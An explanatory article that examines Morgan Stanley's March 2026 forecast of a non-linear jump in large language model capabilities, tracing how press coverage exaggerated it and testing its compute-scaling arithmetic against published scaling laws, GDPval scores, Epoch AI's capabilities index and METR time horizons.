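# Morgan Stanley's March 2026 forecast of an AI breakthrough in the first half of the year

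## What Morgan Stanley said, and when

In March 2026 the American investment bank Morgan Stanley told its clients that artificial intelligence was about to get much better. Its analysts expected the improvement to show between April and June. They reasoned that the leading US AI companies had gathered about ten times the computing power behind their previous models, and they thought the market was unprepared. The forecast spread quickly through business news, then through blogs and consultancies, and its wording changed as it spread.

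An investment bank's research department studies companies, industries and economies for the bank's clients, who include fund managers, pension funds, insurers and other professional investors. Its notes usually advise them which shares to buy or avoid, often with a price target, the price an analyst expects a share to reach. Morgan Stanley's *AI Rate of Change*, a report by the team behind the forecast, is typical. It lists "unfairly sold names", shares the team thought too cheap, and refers readers to a database of about 3,600 stocks and their exposure to AI. Stephen Byrd leads the team as the bank's Global Head of Thematic and Sustainability Research. The full report behind the March forecast went to clients. Outsiders know about it from press accounts, and know its reasoning from the bank's podcast, *Thoughts on the Market*, where Byrd made the same case over several weeks. The forecast's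 date comes from the episode Morgan Stanley's *AI as New Global Power?* (2026).

The forecast concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train an LLM on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models. Byrd spoke of five in the US without naming them. They are presumably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model; a lab can raise it with more chips, better chips or longer training runs. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a model's performance to its compute, data and size. Byrd's version was that ten times the training compute gives about twice the capability. We can call this "the ten-to-two rule."

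### From February to April

Morgan Stanley had made most of its argument by early February. On the podcast of 10 February, Morgan Stanley's Byrd said that a handful of American developers had "10 times the compute they had last year" and would produce models "of unprecedented capability". Byrd expected Chinese developers to fall behind because they lacked the compute, and also expected a wide gap between what the new models could do and what the average user did with them. Byrd did not yet give a month for any of these predictions.

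A few days later the bank's strategists applied the idea to European shares. The public source for their note is a second-hand English summary, Deep News' *The Long-Awaited AI Disruption Has Finally Arrived This Week*, dated 14 February. It contains two stray Chinese characters, which suggests machine translation. According to the summary, the strategists wrote that the five US developers were training their next models on roughly ten times the compute of the current ones. If the scaling laws held in 2026, which they thought likely, several far stronger models would launch in the first half of the year.

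The strategists' evidence of progress came from GDPVal, OpenAI's test in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's on real job tasks. xAI's Grok 4 matched or beat the professionals on 24% of tasks in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so on 71% that December. The strategists were mainly interested in the effect on share prices. They estimated that investors saw AI as a threat to companies making up about 4% of the MSCI Europe share index in mid-January, and 24%, including banks, by 13 February. A month before the bank called the market unprepared, its strategists were already describing some alarm among investors.

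Other research from the bank was less dramatic. *Morgan Stanley predicts AI won't let you retire early* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in the business magazine Fortune on 26 February, covered a report with the more familiar message that workers would have to train for jobs that do not exist yet. A bank of this size publishes many views at once, so "Morgan Stanley predicts" can refer to any of them.

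Asked on 27 February what investors should watch, Byrd put the pace of model progress first "by a mile" and gave a date for the "big reveal" from the five American developers, which should come sometime between April and June. Byrd called this "a bit of speculation", inferred from the labs' chip purchases and access to electricity, and added that a couple of executives had mentioned roughly the same period. Byrd also made the doubling of capability conditional, saying it would follow "if the scaling laws hold".

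Byrd also offered a sign that things were already speeding up. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had found that the length of task they could complete was doubling about every seven months. On that trend, Byrd said, the best model should have managed a little over eight hours, and a new American model had reached about fifteen. (Byrd described these as hours for which a model can act independently. METR's measure is the time a human would need for the task, which is a different thing, since a model may finish it much faster.)

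In the first week of March the bank held its annual technology, media and telecom conference in San Francisco, where the speakers included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. In *AI's Tangible Wins and Disruption* (2026), a Morgan Stanley episode recorded on stage there on 5 March, Byrd said the "continued non-linear improvement of LLMs" was perhaps the most important takeaway. He said the lab executives had sounded "extremely bullish". His evidence now included recent results in physics and mathematics that researchers had reached with an LLM's help, and he gave the timing as "the next several months".

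That was Byrd's reading of the conference. Morgan Stanley's own write-up, *4 Ways the AI Supercycle Is Changing How Companies Operate*, describes a more practical common theme, that companies were putting AI into their core operations and needed it to be reliable, well governed and worth the money.

"Non-linear" is a vague term for a forecast. It literally means progress faster than a straight line over time, which could be either a sudden jump or a continuation of METR's seven-month doubling trend. Byrd clearly meant something more than the trend, having just pointed to a model that beat it.

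The client note followed in the second week of March. Business Insider was the first to report it, on 11 March, in *Morgan Stanley says markets are unprepared for AI disruptions* (2026). According to the article's summary, the bank expected AI models to improve themselves quickly and to disrupt markets further by the middle of the year. The analysts advised clients to invest in AI infrastructure and in assets that AI cannot replace.

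The key sentence comes from a weaker source, Reid (2026), *Morgan Stanley warns a major AI breakthrough will happen in 2026*, published on Supercar Blondie, a website mostly about cars. "The market is not prepared for the non-linear increase in LLM capabilities", the analysts wrote, and this increase, "in our view, will become evident in April-June". There are still good reasons to accept the quotation. Business Insider's headline, published five days before Reid's article, also described markets as unprepared. Fortune's paraphrase of 12 March included a non-linear jump that "will become evident" in the same months. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, published the identical sentence, though it may have copied it from elsewhere.

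Fortune ran two articles by its business editor, Nick Lichtenberg. *‘What will our kids do?’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published on 12 March, covered the conference. Its title is the question investors most often asked the bank's robotics analyst, Adam Jonas. The forecast appears in one sentence near the end, with its original April-to-June window. *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published a day later, is entirely about the forecast. It opens with a "massive AI breakthrough" coming in the first half of 2026, and most later writers repeated this version.

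Both articles end with a notice that Fortune's journalists "used generative AI as a research tool" and that an editor verified the information. Where the articles and the transcripts differ, the transcripts are the better guide to what the bank's analysts said, though the notice does not show that any particular sentence is wrong.

Byrd returned to the subject on 28 April in Morgan Stanley's episode *AI's Next Big Leap* (2026). The host, Tom Wigg, who works in sales and not in the bank's research department, asked whether the latest models meant Byrd's optimistic "bull case" was happening. "Yes! Absolutely", Byrd answered, with two months of the forecast window left. Byrd then said that "through the spring and summer" several models would appear that could do a much larger share of the economy's work, more accurately and at very low cost. This may be an additional prediction about usefulness,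 or it may be the original prediction about capability with a later deadline. The transcript supports either reading, so anyone scoring the forecast has to choose between a deadline of June and one at the end of summer.

### Who said what

Morgan Stanley wrote in its note that the market was not prepared, although people most associate the forecast with the claim that the world is not ready. At a summit in India shortly before the conference, Altman said "The world is not prepared" and predicted "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". Lichtenberg quoted Altman correctly on 12 March, but the next day's headline attributed the warning that "most of the world isn't ready" to Morgan Stanley.

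The two statements differ in scope as well as tone. When a bank's analysts tell clients that the market is unprepared, they mean that share and bond prices do not yet reflect what is coming, and that a client who acts early can profit or avoid a loss. That claim can be tested against prices. A claim about the world covers schools, governments, hospitals and security teams, none of which the quoted sentence mentions.

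The note predicted the breakthrough for April to June, which Lichtenberg described as the "first half of 2026". The phrase may have originated within the bank, since the Deep News summary says its strategists in February expected launches in the first half of the year. The wider window still makes the forecast easier to satisfy. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which set records on several tests, during the week of the conference in early March, within the first half of the year but before the period the note gave.

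The prediction about recursive self-improvement also changed. The term refers to AI systems improving AI systems with little human help, so that each generation speeds up the next. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on leaving the company: "Recursive self-improvement loops likely do live in the next 12 months". ("Do" is presumably a slip for "go".) Lichtenberg printed these words on 12 March. According to the article of 13 March, Ba suggests that such loops "could emerge as early as the first half of 2027".

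Ba was speaking in early 2026, so the twelve months ran out in early 2027, and Ba allowed for any time before then. Fortune's second version gave a similar date as the earliest possible one, which rules out all of 2026, the year that Ba said was "gonna be insane".

It is also unclear how far the bank shared Ba's view. Fortune presents it as a view the report cites, but according to Business Insider's summary, Morgan Stanley itself predicted that models would "self-improve quickly". On 27 February, Byrd himself said only that investors would hear more from AI executives on the subject. In *Buying the AI Infrastructure Dip*, a later page for investors, Morgan Stanley's research department expected self-improvement to "potentially accelerate" AI capabilities but gave no date.

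Another quotation lost its hedging within a day. In the 12 March version, several lab executives were warning that progress would "surprise, and potentially shock, investors", but in the 13 March version they were telling investors to brace for progress that will "shock" them.

### How the claim hardened

Later writers mostly worked from Fortune's second article or from one another, and they added emphasis. Tarawneh (2026), in *Morgan Stanley Just Warned the World*, published by the accounting and consulting firm Crowe, announced a "historic, non-linear explosion" and said that "global institutions agree" on it. The article quotes the note's sentence but changes "LLM capabilities" to "AI capabilities" and ends the quotation before "in our view". AI Productivity's *Morgan Stanley Says AI Breakthrough Coming in First Half of 2026* added governments to those described as unprepared.

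| Date in 2026 | Source | Who is unprepared | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second week of March | Client note, as Reid quotes it | The market | April to June, "in our view" |
| 11 March | Business Insider | Markets | The next few months |
| 13 March | Lichtenberg | Most of the world | First half of 2026 |
| 16 March | Reid, headline | The world | 2026 |
| 16 March | Reid, opening line | Most companies | Sooner than you'd think |
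| Undated | AI Productivity | Most institutions, markets and governments | First half of 2026 |

Coverage of the forecast misrepresented Byrd's admission of speculation most of all. Bowling (2026), in *Morgan Stanley Warns AI Breakthrough Is Months Away*, told small businesses on 24 March that "this is not a tech blog speculating about the future". AlgeriaTech's writer called the forecast one of the most consequential warnings in the history of AI and "not speculative futurism". Both relied on the bank's authority to express a degree of confidence that Byrd had disclaimed on the bank's own podcast.

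Some of the reposts contain plain errors. AlgeriaTech dates the report to 13 March, the day Fortune's article appeared, but Business Insider had covered the report two days earlier. AI Productivity describes the bank's "Intelligence Factory" model as a projection that concentrated compute will produce breakthroughs in AI. According to Fortune, the model projects how far short of power US data centres will fall. Noqta's *Morgan Stanley Warns a Major AI Breakthrough Is Coming in 2026*, with the byline "AI Bot", lists self-improvement by the first half of 2027 among the report's highlights without attributing the claim to Ba. The coverage traces back to one client note and a few hours of conference talk, so finding the forecast on five websites in late March did not amount to five independent confirmations.

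The bank's own language also became more confident, so the reposters are only partly to blame. On 27 February the doubling would happen "if the scaling laws hold". On 5 March Byrd kept the condition but added "we see every sign that they will". By 28 April "a very clear scaling law" had replaced the condition. The only explanation in the April conversation for the added confidence is the new models that Wigg alluded to.

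Morgan Stanley's description of the tenfold increase also changed, partly towards caution. On 10 February, the figure described the compute that the developers had, compared with the year before. On 27 February, it described the compute that all five had assembled to train their current models. On 5 March, Morgan Stanley said "many of the labs" had made a step up, "in some cases 10 x". A lab with ten times the chips does not necessarily use ten times the operations on one training run, because it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. The ten-to-two rule depends only on the operations used in the training run.

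### The predictions to check

Without the additions, the bank's statements from February to April contain these separate predictions:

1. New models from the big US developers would show a faster-than-linear jump in capability, evident between April and June 2026, or by the end of summer on the looser April wording.
2. Those models would have about ten times the training compute of their predecessors and, for that reason, about twice the capability.
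3. Chinese labs would not keep pace, because they lacked the chips.
4. The jump would catch the market unprepared, and AI infrastructure and assets that AI cannot replicate would be the things to own.
5. "Transformative AI", the bank's term for AI that does much human work at a small fraction of the cost, would push prices down and put middle-income jobs at risk.
6. The US would run short of electricity for data centres through 2028.
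7. Recursive self-improvement would begin within twelve months of early 2026. This is Ba's prediction, which the bank passed on to its clients.

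## The case for the forecast: ten times the compute, twice the capability

Morgan Stanley argued that the five big American labs had about ten times as much computing power for training as they had used on their previous models. It expected scaling laws to continue to hold, so the next models would be about twice as capable. This would surprise investors, who expected more gradual progress.

The argument is attractive mainly because it starts from things outsiders can count. A lab cannot easily hide a huge order for chips or a new power supply, even if it keeps the model itself secret until release. Morgan Stanley's analysts cover the companies that sell both, so they have information that few other AI forecasters have. On the 5 March podcast, the bank's Byrd described a forecast of data-centre power demand that its teams build up from the individual chip.

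Byrd also had a reason to expect progress to outpace the trend. On 27 February he said that the models of early 2026 had already beaten expectations, even though the labs had trained them without the new computing power. If he was right, the extra compute would add to progress that was already faster than expected.

### From chip orders to training runs

A lab buys chips, waits for a data centre to house them, trains a model for some months, then tests and releases it. Because these stages take time, chip purchases give advance notice of new models. *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date, puts the construction time for the largest data centres at about two years, so some of the capacity for 2026 was visible well before Byrd spoke. Demand was also strong. Lichtenberg reported that Nvidia's Huang said at the bank's March conference that the big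 US labs needed "a few million" more GPUs, the chips on which they train and run their models.

Chip supply is growing too slowly for five labs to all increase their training compute tenfold within a year, unless they take a larger share of the world's chips, devote more of their own chips to one training run, or train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. The bank itself forecast that Nvidia's sales of computing power would roughly triple each year from 2025 to 2028, according to a February summary by Deep News.

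In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that revenue and new funding had allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to increase their share of the world's computing power, and it expected this to continue in 2026. This makes the first claim plausible, but once the top labs hold most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production does.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that the labs would use their new chips for training. Byrd himself said on Morgan Stanley's podcast on 28 April that there was a "massive shortage of compute". He explained that customers were moving from asking a model questions to using it as an agent, which takes about ten times as many tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). This demand benefits chip owners, but it made it harder for the labs to put all their new capacity into training.

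The prediction about China depends on the same claim, since Byrd thought Chinese labs lacked only chips. If compute matters less than he believed, China's shortage of it matters less too.

### Where the ten-to-two rule comes from

The rule has two sources, neither of them a published study. One is Elon Musk. According to Lichtenberg, the bank's researchers highlighted a recent interview in which Musk said that ten times the compute would in effect double a model's "intelligence". The researchers added that the scaling laws behind this claim were "holding firm".

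Musk founded xAI, so he had seen training results that outsiders had not, but he also had models to sell. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he called it "the smartest AI in the world" (Fortune, 2025). His estimate is useful as an informed guess, but the bank needed better support for a number so important to its forecast.

The other source is Byrd's own reading of past models. On 28 April he said that anyone who compared training compute with capabilities over "the last couple of years" would find a very clear law that about ten times the compute gives twice the capability. He named no models and did not say how he had measured capability.

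Two years is a short period from which to derive such a law. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is a factor of 25 over two years, enough for about one and a half doublings of capability under the rule. In the same two years, labs also improved their algorithms and data, and began training models to reason through a problem before answering. A plot of capability against compute doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of compute, so ten times the compute on its own could add less capability than the plot suggests.

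By June the bank was more cautious in print. *The Ten Laws of AI Investing* (AdvisorAnalyst, 2026), a summary of a Morgan Stanley report, lists four risks for investors. The first is that scaling laws "may be flattening", so that more compute no longer brings proportional gains. The wording is odd, since gains were never proportional under the bank's own rule that ten times the compute doubles capability.

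### The arithmetic

Let C be the training compute and K the capability that results. The rule describes a power law:

K = k × C^a

Here k is a constant that depends on the units. If multiplying C by 10 multiplies K by 2, then 10^a = 2, so a is the base-10 logarithm of 2, or about 0.30. Capability is then proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.30.

| Training compute | Capability | Compute added since the previous row |
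|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 4 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 900 |

Each doubling of capability takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so the curve of capability against compute rises steeply at first and then flattens.

How fast capability improves over time depends on how fast compute grows. Suppose a lab starts with 1 unit of compute and adds 9 each year. Its models are twice as capable after one year but only 2.4 times as capable after two, and the improvement keeps slowing. If compute instead multiplies by a fixed factor g every year, capability multiplies by g^0.30 every year, which is exponential growth. The acceleration Byrd described therefore comes entirely from the labs' spending, and it lasts only as long as they can keep multiplying that spending or get more computation for the same money.

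At Epoch AI's figure of fivefold compute growth a year (g = 5), capability grows by a factor of 5^0.30, or about 1.62, each year and doubles every 1/log₁₀(5) = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Epoch AI's research overview gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year, which puts the doubling time between about 15 and 20 months. If the labs' compute growth fell to the 2.5-fold annual rate of world chip sales, capability would take about two and a half years to double.

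Byrd said on 10 February that the developers had ten times the compute they had the year before. If all of it went into training, capability would double in a year, compared with a 62% rise from the usual growth in compute. The new models would be about 23% more capable than the trend implied (2 divided by 1.62), which is a real acceleration but a much smaller one than "twice as capable from here" suggests. If the previous models were 17 months old instead of 12, the tenfold increase would be exactly on trend, with no acceleration.

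The best argument for a visible jump is that compute grows in steps, because labs buy chips in large batches and train major new models only occasionally. A smooth average can hide these steps. If five labs took the same step within three months, the change would be striking even if the long-run trend stayed the same.

The argument assumes that "twice as capable" has a clear meaning. It does for METR's measure, the length of task a model can complete, but that length was already doubling every seven months, much faster than the rule would produce. The phrase is unclear for test scores, because a model that gets 71% of its answers right cannot get 142% right. One could say that capability doubles when errors halve, but Byrd did not say that, and a different definition would give a different exponent.

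### What published scaling laws predict

The scaling laws in the research literature describe something other than the rule that ten times the compute doubles capability, although Byrd's phrase "if the scaling laws hold" suggests that researchers had already established that rule.

Scaling laws predict training loss. During training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

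Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss falls as a power of the compute used, over many orders of magnitude, if model size and the amount of data grow suitably. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%.

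Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E, about 1.69 in their fit, is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

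Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a model of their own, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula gives a model of that size a loss of about 1.94. If a lab used ten times the compute, and made both the model and the data about 3.2 times larger, the loss would fall to about 1.86. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token would rise from about 14% to 15.5%. (Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who re-analysed the results in 2024, found errors in the fit. Their corrected values lead to a similarly small change.)

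The formula doesn't show whether a change of that size makes a model twice as intelligent. Small reductions in loss have gone with large improvements in what models can do, which is why labs pay for them. But how much a given reduction improves useful ability has to be measured, and it varies from task to task. Someone who says the scaling laws are holding may mean only that loss is still falling as predicted, which could be true while capability grows by much more or much less than a factor of two.

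Chinchilla also shows that capability depends on more than compute. It used about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, and performed better on most tests. The improvement came from training a smaller model on more data.

More recent evidence relates capability directly to time and compute. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. If compute accounts for the whole increase, each tenfold rise in compute has added about 20 points. Steady gains from exponentially growing compute are broadly consistent with Musk's claim. They do not confirm that ten times the compute doubles capability,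 because the index has no natural zero, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80. The difference between 14 and 6 points a year also shows how much the type of training matters, in addition to the amount.

The rule is compatible with the research on scaling but does not follow from it. The bank started from a well-supported finding about prediction error, but its claim that ten times the compute doubles intelligence is much less certain.

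### GDPval: 24%, 71% and 83%

The bank's most concrete evidence of progress came from GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The researchers chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations that have the highest total earnings and consist mainly of work on a computer. The test has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts.

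Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. A typical task comes with reference files, requires a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and takes a professional about seven hours. For the main results, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the model's work at least as good. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

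This is a much better guide to economic value than an exam, but it leaves out a large part of most jobs. Every task is fully specified in advance, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask a colleague what the client really wants. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it shorter instructions that left it to work out some of what the task required.

The March report, as Lichtenberg described it, added GPT-5.4's score of 83% to the strategists' February figures of 24% and 71%. The 24% makes the rise look steeper than it was, because it was Grok 4's score, and Grok 4 was not the best model available in July 2025, the bank's starting point. OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored about 35%. In August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reached 47.6%, almost twice Grok 4's score.

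| Model | Developer | Released | GDPval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | about 35% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | about 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 83.0% |

(The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a cost analysis in which Patwardhan and colleagues define a win as beating the professional. Counting ties could only raise them.)

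Odds are better than percentages for judging the speed of improvement because percentages cannot go above 100. Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional about 0.9 times for every loss, GPT-5.2 about 2.4 times and GPT-5.4 about 4.9 times. The odds doubled roughly every three months, both from August to December and from December to March, which is a very fast but nearly constant pace. In the bank's own series, which starts with Grok 4, the odds double every seven or eight weeks until December and then more slowly, so that series does not accelerate throughout either.

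Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they were not tested under quite the same conditions, since OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2. Between those two releases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 144 Elo points above GPT-5.2 on a version of the test, according to *GPT-5.4*, an article on the German technology news site heise online. In Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, a lead of that size corresponds to winning about 70% of direct comparisons. OpenAI and Anthropic use slightly different versions of the test, so Opus 4.6 could not be compared exactly with GPT-5.4.

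Patwardhan and colleagues described the progress of OpenAI's models on the test, up to GPT-5, as "roughly linear" over time. The bank's strategists treated the same test as a prime example of non-linear acceleration. The jump to GPT-5.2 came after the paper, and the rise from 39% to 71% in four months was well above the earlier pace. This gives the bank's reading some support, but a single jump by one company is limited evidence.

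GDPval is even weaker as evidence for the ten-to-two rule. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, yet it has the lowest score in the table. Labs rarely publish such figures, so a rival may have used more compute. Grok 4 scored low partly because it often promised a file and failed to deliver it, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. A lab can fix such faults without a bigger training run. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's score by about five percentage points just by improving its instructions, including telling it to check its work for formatting errors.

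The strategists also repeated a claim that models do these tasks about 100 times faster than experts and at a hundredth of the cost. Those ratios leave out the time an expert spends checking the result. In the paper's analysis, a professional needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 needs about 4 minutes, but its work loses to the expert's 61% of the time, and then the professional has to do the whole task. The average total is about 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If we put GPT-5.4's 83% into the same formula and assume the same speed and checking time, the figure rises to about 2.2, still far below 100.

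Lichtenberg's article presented GPT-5.4's 83% on GDPval as a sign that gains were "already outpacing expectations". In OpenAI's other results, how much the model improved on GPT-5.2 depended on the test. Its score rose from 47.3% to 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer, and from 18.8% to 27.1% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-grade mathematics problems. But it rose only from 55.6% to 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and fell from 59.5% to 56.0% on a test of financial research.

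### Physics, mathematics and the people who build the models

At the conference on 5 March, Byrd gave two examples of what he called "breakthrough capabilities in creativity". He said that three of the world's best physicists had worked with an LLM about three weeks earlier to solve a previously unsolved problem, and that a team of mathematicians had done the same a couple of days before he spoke. Byrd did not name the researchers, the problems or the models, so his listeners could not judge how much of the work the LLM had done.

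The examples answer the common objection that a system trained to predict text can only repeat what people have already written, since a new result in physics is not in the training data. But two successes do not show how often the models failed or how much they had improved since the year before, so they cannot establish a rate of progress. The examples also came from models that predated the extra compute, at least by Byrd's account of the models of early 2026. They are evidence that AI was already better than many investors thought, but not that the next models would be twice as good.

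The executives' statements are harder to weigh. Besides the general warnings of a surprise, Altman said he could imagine one to five people running a whole company within the next few years. Lab executives knew things Byrd could not observe, including how their unreleased models performed, but they were also speaking to investors when their companies needed enormous sums for chips. Huang, who summed up the conference as "Compute equals revenue," runs a company that sells those chips.

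The executives' statements are more useful for judging when new models would arrive than how large the advance would be. An executive knows roughly when the next model is due, and a false date would soon become embarrassing. Their dates also matched Byrd's own estimate, which is reasonably good evidence that new models were coming in the spring. The word "shock" is too vague for any later result to clearly disprove.

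The pieces of evidence are also less independent than they look. Musk, who runs a lab, supplied the rule that ten times the compute doubles capability. OpenAI designed GDPval and reported the scores of 71% and 83%, and lab executives supplied the dates and the excitement. The bank itself mainly contributed the count of chips and electricity, which is the strongest part of the argument but supports only its first step.

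### Why investors would be surprised

The last claim is that humans are not good at understanding non-linear change. The strategists said this in February, and in April Wigg made a similar point while interviewing Byrd, saying the market had been "thinking about AI in linear terms" and should expect exponential improvement. If they are right, investors would expect the next model to improve on the current one by about as much as the current one improved on the one before, and a doubling would surprise them.

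The bank offered little evidence of what investors expected. On 5 March, Byrd said that the bank's survey of companies showed growing benefits from AI, but that investors had quickly turned negative. He said he was surprised that the market was "fast forwarding to very powerful AI". His comments suggest that some investors had, in one sense, already anticipated the forecast, because they were selling shares out of fear of very powerful AI.

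Byrd could reply that investors had anticipated it badly. In April he argued that they "can't sell everything" and would have to work out which businesses AI would disrupt, which it would help and which were immune. On this view, investors could be both frightened and unprepared, because they had priced in a general fear of AI without knowing what the new models would be able to do. That makes the claim more reasonable but harder to test. If software shares fell after a new release, the model might have surprised investors, or they might still be acting on the fears they had in February.

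## The case that progress was fast but steady

Morgan Stanley expected progress to speed up in 2026. In Lichtenberg's summary of its report, the curve "only gets steeper from here". A simpler view is that progress sped up in 2024, when labs began training models to reason at length, and had been steady since. Someone who held this view would also have expected much better models by June, because progress was already fast, but would have had no reason to expect more improvement from April to June than in any other three months.

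To choose between these views, we need a measure of capability that stays useful for several years, and most benchmarks don't. Epoch AI estimates that models typically reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) stays useful for longer by combining many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon does so by using tasks that take humans from one second to more than 20 hours.

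### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. In the index, the models are the students and the benchmarks are the exams:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50% on it.

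Epoch AI estimates all these values together. A model gets a high C by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a high D if capable models do badly on it. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests.

The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The scale is least certain at the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them.

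### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

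Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For example, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to figures METR (2026) published in March. These horizons imply that β is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The model should complete about 60% of 6-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

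These tasks come with complete instructions and are marked automatically. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the project might be faster. The horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.

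The time a task takes people is still a fairly good guide to how hard it is for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found a strong relationship between the two overall, with a noticeable kink for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes.

### The change in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Using only the 17 models that had set a new record, it compared a single straight line through their scores with two lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was in April 2024. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15.5 points a year after it.

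The evidence for a break is good, though not overwhelming. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the break could have come as early as March 2023 or as late as August 2024. Epoch AI found a similar break in METR's data, a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

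At 15.5 points a year, the index rises about 4 points in an ordinary quarter. The leading model at the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154, with an uncertainty interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is as wide as five months of normal progress, so a leap within a single quarter would be detectable in the index only if it were large or appeared in several models.

METR's own trend also became faster than its original seven-month doubling. In January 2026 METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated, as it explained in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The result depends on the starting year:

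| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 95% interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days. Part of the difference between the two columns comes from the choice of tasks. With the new set, METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, an early model, and rose by 55% for GPT-5, a later one, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the results for the best models depend most on estimated times.

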